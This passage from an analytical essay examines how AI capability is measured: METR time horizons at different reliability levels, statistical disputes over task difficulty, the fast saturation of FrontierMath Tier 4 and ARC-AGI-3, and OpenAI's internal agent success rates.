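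Long tasks mainly help measure the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is much shorter. When commentators worried in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, had broken METR's chart, Marcus replied that the existing suite still had plenty of headroom at 80% success. If the 50% horizon is 5 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about one and a half to three hours, and METR already had tasks of that length.

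This suggests that the 80% horizon could be a more durable measure as models outgrow a suite, but it doesn't work very well with METR's two-number curve. If there are too few hard tasks to estimate the 50% horizon precisely, there are also too few to estimate the slope, and METR needs both to calculate the 80% horizon. To use the headroom, a researcher would have to directly estimate success on tasks that take one to three hours.

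The November report's doubling time of about 3.6 months, quoted earlier, is a single rate, so it doesn't show whether the 50% and 80% horizons are still rising together. Kinniment and colleagues have one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, and another on diagnostics for the time horizons. A dispute about METR's earlier data shows that difficulty matters a great deal for the 80% horizon.

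### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so an "80% horizon" can mean either the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random.

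The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% success but different horizons at 80%, where hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has odds of four to one, or 80%, on a typical half-hour task. If a third of half-hour tasks are typical, a third have odds ten times better and a third have odds ten times worse, the model's success rates are 80%, 98% and 29%, which average only 69%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%. With even odds on the typical task, the three rates would be 50%, 91% and 9%, which average exactly 50%.

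To find out how much this matters, Moss reanalysed METR's data with item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method gives each AI model one ability score and each task a difficulty. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but a task can be easier or harder than average for its length. Difficulty varied so much that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as a typical task 22 times as long.

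Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on typical tasks and 48 seconds on random ones, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss considers random tasks the better guide in practice, since someone who gives a model a half-hour job doesn't know whether it will be one of the hard ones.

Kwa objected that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition than Moss had assumed. When METR fits its curve, the data for one-hour tasks include every run on every task of about an hour, including unusually hard ones. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it couldn't have calculated the typical-task horizon. Moss accepted that calling METR's horizons typical-task horizons had been wrong, but doubted that they exactly matched either definition.

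The replies also showed how far apart the estimates are. For the newest model in the original version of Moss's analysis, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated 110 minutes for typical tasks and five for random ones, while METR estimated 42. Kwa expected a better model of the data to raise METR's figure for random tasks, and to raise it even more for typical ones, but Moss's estimate for random tasks is lower than METR's.

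Barry had meanwhile built his own Bayesian model. Like Moss, he thought the random-task definition was right. But his 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's, so his estimates and Moss's differed by much more than a factor of ten. Barry cautioned that his 50% horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's too, and that most of the differences were within the margins of error.

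Barry suspected that the disagreement came from tasks that nobody had timed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks in the suite and uses an expert's estimate instead. Barry recalled hearing of a check in which only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. If an expert guesses that a three-hour task takes 30 minutes, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard half-hour task. Barry kept the estimated tasks separate and defined his horizons only for tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that this could plausibly explain the shorter horizons.

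Barry convincingly explains at least part of the gap. Mistakes in METR's labels shouldn't count as model failures when estimating how often a model succeeds on jobs that really take half an hour. But this argument doesn't show that Barry's longer horizons are correct. Moss thinks a proper answer requires modelling the individual human times, which METR's public data don't include. Moss also thinks any estimate of 80% horizons from the public data depends heavily on its assumptions.

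If tasks of every length vary equally in difficulty, switching from typical to random tasks lowers the 80% horizon by the same factor at every date, so its doubling time doesn't change. The switch does delay milestones. Assuming exponential growth, Moss projects that a model will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028. At 80% success, the projected date is February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones.

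Task-length labels probably become less accurate as tasks get longer, since few of the longest tasks have measured human times. As the 80% horizon moves into tasks with estimated lengths, errors in the estimates will lower it more, so its growth could appear to slow even if models keep improving at the same rate. Adding very long tasks whose lengths are also estimated could make this worse.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

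For some work, even 80% reliability is far too low. Kwa mentions tasks where errors are serious or hard to spot, which may not be worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Marcus is right that METR's chart doesn't cover reliability levels that high.

In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. A model that succeeds on exactly 99% of tasks has about a 5% chance of solving 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so if a model solves all 300, a researcher can be fairly confident that its true success rate is at least 99%. A perfect score on 50 tasks is much weaker evidence, because a model that fails one task in 20 still has an 8% chance of solving them all.

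The same calculation shows why researchers can feasibly test for 80% reliability but not 99%. A perfect score on 14 tasks is enough to be equally confident of 80% reliability, and 95% takes 59 tasks. METR's January suite has 228 tasks in total. Six bands of task length, each ending at four times the length at which it starts, would cover tasks from one minute to about 68 hours. Testing for 99% reliability with 300 tasks per band would take 1,800 tasks, about eight times as many as METR had.

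Running the same model on the same task many times doesn't help much in measuring reliability, because the runs mostly give the same result. The tasks also have to be varied and realistic. Otherwise a suite could lack a kind of task that the model fails at in actual use, and the model would appear more reliable than it is.

Label noise would have to be far below 1% as well. Kwa gives the example of a suite on which scores can't rise above 98% because the remaining tasks are broken or unfair. No model could reach 99% at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. It would stay at zero however much the models improved, and a forecaster who took it at face value would conclude that there had been no progress at high reliability. The 95% horizon would have the same problem on a suite where one task in 20 is faulty.

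### People miss the bar too

An AI model that fails to reach 80% or 99% reliability may still match people, because METR's human participants also succeeded less often on longer tasks. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%. An AI model with an 80% horizon of one month would then be far more reliable on such tasks than the people in METR's data.

The 3% deserves little weight because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours. The human success rates on those tasks are also doubtful. METR considers them a weak baseline because the participants had too little incentive to succeed, and Kwa notes in METR's list of limitations that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

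METR excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If a failed six-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the task lengths would be longer, and so would the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

An alternative to a fixed bar is to ask up to what length a model is more reliable than people. METR fits a success curve to its human participants as well as to each AI model. At the task length *t* where the two curves cross, the model and the people have equal odds of success:

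(h_m/t)^β_m = (h_p/t)^β_p,

where h_m and β_m are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and h_p and β_p are the people's. Solving for *t* gives

log t = (β_m log h_m − β_p log h_p) / (β_m − β_p).

GPT-5 succeeds more often than METR's participants did on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours. This human-crossing horizon is roughly twice its 50% horizon. In an exponential trend fitted to the models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-crossing horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

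The human-crossing horizon is unstable because its formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope. As the model's slope approaches the human one, the horizon goes to infinity. Opus 4.5's curve is almost exactly as flat as the human curve, so its human-crossing horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people had tried harder and done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give 36 minutes.

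The slope that produces the 800,000 years also gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on the original suite. The flat curve makes the model look unreliable when measured against a fixed success threshold, but limitless when compared with people. Neither conclusion holds if the curve is flat mainly because of a few failures on easy tasks and some incorrect human completion times.

A better human comparison would use people who know the field and are told to keep testing their work until they are very confident it's right. Their success rate would show how much reliability a given task allows, and how many of the remaining failures are caused by the task itself. The AI models would need the same instructions, since neither people nor models usually work to a standard of 99% reliability unless asked.

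## What happened on the hardest benchmark items?

On benchmarks made of problems that AI models couldn't solve, scores have risen much faster than expected from METR's success curves. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. With a slope of 0.6 and a time horizon that doubles every four months, it would have reached only 18%. How fast a score rises also depends on how similar the problems are in difficulty, so this gap doesn't mean that METR's chart understates progress by that much.

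### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with three tiers of problems, from hard undergraduate questions to ones a PhD student might meet early in research. The leading models solved fewer than 2%. As models improved, Epoch added a fourth tier on 11 July 2025. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the tier's 50 problems, typically by turning a few weeks of their own research into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

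Two of the problems are public, and Epoch scored models on the other 48. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score that July, solving three problems (6.3%). Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 solved none.

| Date | Record holder | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | Original |
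| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |
| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Corrected |

The early records depend on very few problems. GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by only one problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The jump in January was larger. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

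Epoch AI changed its testing conditions over time. It ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website instead of using its usual software. In November 2025 it also gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) because they were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

The biggest change came in June 2026, when Epoch replaced the problem set. OpenAI had noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected, so Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them one by one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems in all four tiers and removed another 12, changing or removing 42% in total. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

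Much of the jump from 38% to 88% probably came from these repairs. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies most of its figures from Epoch's data, lists 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, before the correction. The standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The repairs alone could explain a gap of that size. A model that solved 19 sound problems on the original set, and then all 12 repaired ones as well, would go from 19 out of 48 (39.6%) to 31 out of 41 (76%). GPT-5 Pro, a weaker model, went from 13% to 19.5%.

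Astra scored 97.6% by solving 40 of 41 problems. It also solved the last problem that no AI model had solved in any earlier run, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one new problem by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

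OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it's the opposite of what we'd expect if that access had given the model an unfair advantage.

Few people expected scores on the tier to rise so quickly. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put a 4% chance on the best score reaching 90% by the end of the year, and more than half of the probability on a best score between 60% and 80%. But the tier can still distinguish between models behind the leaders. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% and Mistral Large 4 scored 27%.

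### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

The nonprofit ARC Prize designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another, and the model has to work out the rule. The best models scored in the low single digits when the benchmark came out in March 2025. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 45.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with its Deep Think mode in November 2025 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2 in December. Google reported 84.6% for a newer version of Deep Think in February 2026.

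The AI Stats list also gives ARC-AGI-2 scores of 40% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Mini in April 2025. These entries are almost certainly wrong, because both models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% seven months later. A trend fitted to the list without checking it would show scores barely changing for most of 2025.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

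The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, and that the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score had similarly risen from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI tested it with settings that kept its reasoning.

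OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score and calls the benchmark saturated. A trend that starts at 0.50% should end at 62.7%, because the 99.9% reflects both a better model and a better harness. But a model that forgets its reasoning after every move is at an artificial disadvantage, so the early scores probably understated what models could do.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly. They had gone from about 5% to 25% during the first ten months of 2025. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Two months later, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 64.5%, but one company's results over two months are not enough to establish a slowdown. Most of the 2026 results allow models to use tools, which may explain part of the rise since October.

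### Telling a slowdown from saturation

A score has to level off as it approaches 100%, even if models keep improving at the same rate. A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a way to tell this effect from a real slowdown.

Suppose that the lengths of a benchmark's tasks are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The commenter found that this seems to hold for SWE-bench Verified. Suppose also that the logarithm of the time horizon *h* rises steadily, and that a model solves the tasks shorter than its horizon. Its score at time *t* is then

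score(t) = Φ((log h(t) − μ) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. The score traces a symmetrical S-shape. Going from 50% to 90% takes exactly as long as going from 10% to 50%. If progress slows down on the way, the upper half takes longer. On a chart of how many tasks models newly solve each month, this shows up as a fatter right tail.

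Converting each score into standard deviations from the midpoint makes the test easier to read, because steady progress then gives a straight line. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro's 19.5% is 0.86 standard deviations below the midpoint, Fable 5's 88% is 1.17 above it and Astra's 97.6% is 1.98 above it. Scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations a month from October 2025 to June 2026 and by 0.27 a month from June to September, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

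The result is fragile, however. If Astra had missed three problems instead of one, the final stretch would have been only a third as fast. The commenter expected the signal from any single benchmark to be weak and suggested combining several. Combining them would require each benchmark to keep the same problems and harness throughout, which few do.

### False ceilings

Before proposing this test, the commenter fitted S-curves with an adjustable ceiling to scores on four leaderboards to estimate what share of tasks was impossible. All the fits leveled off below 80%. The commenter thought it implausible that more than 20% of the tasks were faulty, so took the low ceilings as a sign that progress was slowing. Researchers who had reviewed SWE-bench Verified replied that 5% to 10% of its problems were faulty.

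Later scores on SWE-bench Verified exceeded the supposed ceiling. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An S-curve fitted only to early scores gives a poor estimate of the ceiling, because many ceilings fit those scores about equally well.

But faulty problems were also more common than the reviewers thought. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems have no flaws. A model that solved every problem correctly but was marked wrong on those 82 would score 84%.

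Mythos Preview's score is higher than that, so it must have passed some of the flawed tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which may explain this. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details that a flawed test requires but that are missing from the problem description. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores on this benchmark while leaked solutions raised them, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

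Epoch AI ran models repeatedly on the first three tiers of FrontierMath to try to find a ceiling on how many problems they could solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that a single run of GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems, and 32 runs together solved 46%. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, but the last 16 together added only 1.5. Epoch also sampled ten of the unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

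Including 95 runs of other models raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. Epoch guessed that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems, even if rerun endlessly. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that the models seemed unable to solve.

Eight months later, the audit found errors in 43% of the problems in these tiers, and Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected versions. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been faulty. This doesn't prove Epoch's estimate wrong, because that estimate was about the models of 2025. The ordinary trend line was the better guide to the next models. Epoch had used it to project that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

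As models improve, faulty problems make up a growing share of their remaining failures. This may be why OpenAI found such a high rate of flawed tests when it looked only at problems that models often failed.

It also weakens an argument in favor of watching the hardest items. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe an item's power to separate models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

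where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models and *z* measures how far the item has leaked or become predictable. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability. As models improve, the useful information therefore moves to the hardest items. Esposito and Zhang add that leaks affect easy items more, which makes the hard ones even more valuable. But their formula has no term for a wrong answer key, and a problem that every model fails is also the most likely to have one.

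The suspicion isn't always justified. Tier 4's last unsolved problem had passed an audit, and Astra then solved it much as its author had intended. An unsolved item is good evidence of a model's limits only after someone has checked the item independently, preferably by having a second expert solve it without seeing the answer.

### Why the speeds differ

Converting scores into logits, the natural logarithms of the odds, makes speeds of progress easier to compare. Steady progress on a fixed set of problems should add roughly the same number of logits each month.

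| Problem set | Period | Best score | Gain in logits | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated for a slope of 0.6 and four-month doublings | 14 months | 5% to 18% | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 to April 2026 | 5% to 65% | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | October 2025 to June 2026 | 29% to 87% | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 to June 2026 | 13% to 88% | 3.9 | 0.49 |
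| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 6.7 | 0.48 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March to September 2026 | 0.5% to 62.7% | 5.8 | About 1 |

ARC-AGI-3 scores are also higher when a model finishes in fewer moves, so the last row is only a rough guide. Astra's two scores on that benchmark differ by 6.4 logits, so changing the harness had a larger effect than half a year of new models.

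Corrections to Tier 4's problems don't explain how fast its scores rose. GPT-5 Pro and Astra both have scores on the corrected set, and the gain between them is 5.1 logits in 11 months, or 0.47 a month. A steeper success curve isn't enough to explain the rise either, since using the more typical slope of 0.87 only increases the calculated gain over 14 months from 1.5 logits to 2.1. The small number of problems matters more, but even if Astra's true success rate were 87%, about the lowest that 40 correct answers out of 41 reasonably allow, the gain would still be 4.8 logits.

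One explanation is that Tier 4's problems are all about equally hard for AI. If nearly all the problems require the same level of ability, the score rises quickly once models reach that level, rather than gradually as it would if difficulty varied more. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score moved through 3.6 standard deviations on the bell curve of problem difficulty. A horizon that doubles every four months would double 3.5 times in that period. So if mathematical ability grew at METR's rate, one standard deviation of difficulty in Tier 4 corresponded to about one doubling of task length.

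METR tasks that take people equally long appear to vary far more in difficulty for AI models than Tier 4 problems do. A slope of 0.6 would result if the difficulty of equally long tasks had a standard deviation of about 4.4 doublings in length, or a factor of 20. Moss found a similar spread in METR's data.

The other explanation is that models improved faster at mathematics than at METR's mostly software tasks. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the speed partly to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes in training. Programming shares some of this advantage because a computer can run the tests, but many of METR's longer tasks involve more than producing one checkable answer.

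The score history of a single benchmark can't separate these explanations. If problems are half as spread out in difficulty, the score rises just as it would if ability grew twice as fast. Comparing two problem sets from the same field helps, because ability should grow about equally on both. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the odds of success rose about 49-fold on Tier 4 and 16-fold on the first three tiers. The audit corrected or removed a similar share of problems in each set, so errors probably don't explain the difference. The first three tiers range from undergraduate exercises to research questions, so their scores probably rose more slowly because their problems vary more in difficulty.

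But the first three tiers gained logits at more than three times the calculated rate. This is probably both because their problems are also much more alike than METR's tasks and because AI improved faster at mathematics. There's no good way to tell how much each contributed without knowing how long people need for each problem.

Several problems can also become solvable at once because they share an obstacle. In Epoch's repeated runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. It was the only model in Epoch's comparison that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results. Giving a model one missing tool or skill can produce what looks like a burst of progress, even if nothing else about the model has changed.

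### Choosing problems because models fail them

Designers of hard benchmarks want problems that current models can't solve. They also usually need a human expert who can solve them, so that there's an answer to check against. These two requirements limit the problems to a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and every problem in a set is four to six doublings beyond the best model. Models would solve nothing for 16 months, then solve the entire set over the next eight. Their ability would grow at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only the score would think progress had stalled and then suddenly sped up. Difficulty is less sharply bounded in real sets, so models solve some problems early, as they did with three on Tier 4 before or around its launch.

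How a benchmark's scores rise over time depends on how its designers choose the problems. If they take a broad collection and remove only the problems that current models solve, many of the remaining ones will be only slightly too hard for those models. Scores then rise immediately instead of starting slowly, and they level off later, when only the very hard problems are left. That later slowdown doesn't show that AI progress has slowed.

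The selection also explains why so many hard benchmarks saturate at about the same time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a common recipe of text-only problems that experts can solve in several hours and whose answers are easy to grade. Benchmarks that follow it test similar abilities at similar levels, so their saturation dates aren't independent evidence of fast progress. Epoch considers the recipe obsolete and suggests alternatives, including problems that no human has solved.

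Difficulty should vary much more when problems aren't limited to those humans have solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, in the same month it saturated Tier 4.

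In October, OpenAI published more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI notes that they solved many of the problems on the list. They don't count towards the benchmark score because OpenAI produced them outside the benchmark's rules. But they show that a score of 3% tells us little about how soon the remaining problems will be solved, since every unsolved problem counts as zero. Some may have needed only a stronger model or a larger budget, while others could stay open for decades.

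## Where has performance at the tail improved slowly?

Two series appear to show slow growth at the tail. One is the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks in 2026, though that evidence is fragile. The other is the horizon of Tesla's driving software, which METR found was doubling only about every 20 months. Most other examples of poor performance at the tail, including a much-reported top score of 12% on a new test of professional work, are each from a single date, so they can't show how fast performance is improving.

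Forecasts depend heavily on whether models are only behind on some kinds of work or are also improving more slowly on them. Suppose models' time horizon doubles every four months on benchmarks and is 33 times shorter on some other kind of work. If it doubles just as fast on that work, the gap is about five doublings, so models reach a given horizon there about 20 months later than on benchmarks. If it doubles only every eight months, the gap grows by another factor of eight over the next two years, and the delay keeps getting longer.

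### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that horizons estimated from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI agents can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Predicting the models' METR horizons from their ECI scores with a rule of thumb gives roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Google published data for only one period, but from OpenAI's monthly data Naam finds that the 80% horizon there grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies.

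OpenAI's data come from its staff's everyday use of coding agents. In September, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded at what a researcher asked for, and sorting the tasks by estimates of how long a person would take. METR, by contrast, times people on most of its tasks and scores the results with a program. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

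OpenAI's two reports also treat human help differently. In the September data, a task could count as a success even if the researcher stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November rates as covering tasks completed without human intervention. By that measure, an agent that finishes a six-hour task after one correction has failed. Naam mentions that OpenAI updated its methodology between the reports, so the two series shouldn't be joined.

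Some of the gap between these tasks and the benchmarks comes from how task length is defined. METR's task lengths are the times a skilled newcomer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own experienced staff would take, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four.

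Badly specified requests also shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible as written, an agent needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of eight to one instead of four to one. With a slope of 0.6, this divides the 80% horizon by about three, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a third. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at all the others to reach 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and says that none of his overall conclusions change much with the size of this correction.

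His claim about growth matters more for forecasts, but it is harder to establish. METR's trend has a four-month doubling time, so it predicts only one doubling between June and October. Showing that this doubling didn't happen requires estimates of the 80% horizon at both dates that are accurate to well within a factor of two.

OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. If we assume that every task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and every task in the four-to-eight-hour group takes 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), we can draw METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates. This gives the following slopes and horizons.

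| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

These results support Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, but they also show fast progress on long tasks. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. Over seven months, METR's trend predicts a factor of 2.1 with a slope of 0.6, or 2.9 with a slope of 0.87. Success on tasks of several hours therefore rose at least as fast as the trend predicts. The 80% horizon hardly moved because the success curve became flatter.

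The 19-month figure is unreliable. The curve has two adjustable parameters and passes through two points, so there is no spare data to test its shape, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the shortest tasks used. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a doubling time of about six months. Naam's own figure uses more of OpenAI's data, so its close match with the 16 minutes here is partly luck.

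### Do researchers hand over harder tasks?

A forecaster can reply that OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon can stay flat.

A small change in task difficulty could hide one doubling between June and October. A typical half-hour task in October would only have to be as hard for AI as a typical one-hour task in June. Among METR tasks that take people equally long, difficulty for AI has a standard deviation of about 4.4 doublings, by the estimate given earlier. If OpenAI's tasks vary as much, a shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough, and probably nobody would notice it.

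Some evidence suggests that the tasks did change in this direction. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Longer tasks alone don't explain a flat horizon, because OpenAI groups tasks by length and a longer task moves to another group. For a change in tasks to explain it, the tasks within each group would have to get harder. That could happen if researchers who once asked for each small step now ask for the whole experiment. The easy steps would become part of longer requests, and the remaining short requests would be the harder ones.

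But the mix of work also changed, which probably made success easier. Between January and August, technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably at OpenAI, and these are among the tasks that agents do best. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 79% for monitoring, compared with 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

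The overall success rate would rise by 11 percentage points, without any improvement in the models, if a fifth of all tasks switched from writing serving code, where agents succeed 25% of the time, to monitoring. An 11-point rise is almost half the gain on tasks of two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate.

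So the reply weakens Naam's argument about growth and the good news about long tasks equally. Delegation alone could explain both results only if short tasks had become harder while long ones became easier. OpenAI could largely settle this by reporting success for each combination of task length and kind of work, and averaging the results with the same weights every month. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would be even better.

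OpenAI's researchers value the agents even though the agents' 80% horizons are short. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher who checks the result can use an agent that fails half the time, as long as checking is much quicker than doing the work. The 80% horizon matters more where nobody checks, or where checking takes almost as long as the task.

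A short 80% horizon also doesn't rule out faster AI research. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup it found in Anthropic's capability index to the use of AI in research. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speedup. Both results concern the index, so neither shows how reliable the agents were on individual tasks.

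### Consistency over repeated runs

A high average can also hide inconsistency. A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly nine times out of ten will still let down many customers who make the same request. Researchers measure this with pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If a benchmark has *N* tasks and the model succeeds at task *i* with probability p_i, then

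pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_N^k) / N.

Pass^k counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. In its repeated runs of FrontierMath, Epoch AI instead counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so more attempts raise that score and lower pass^k.

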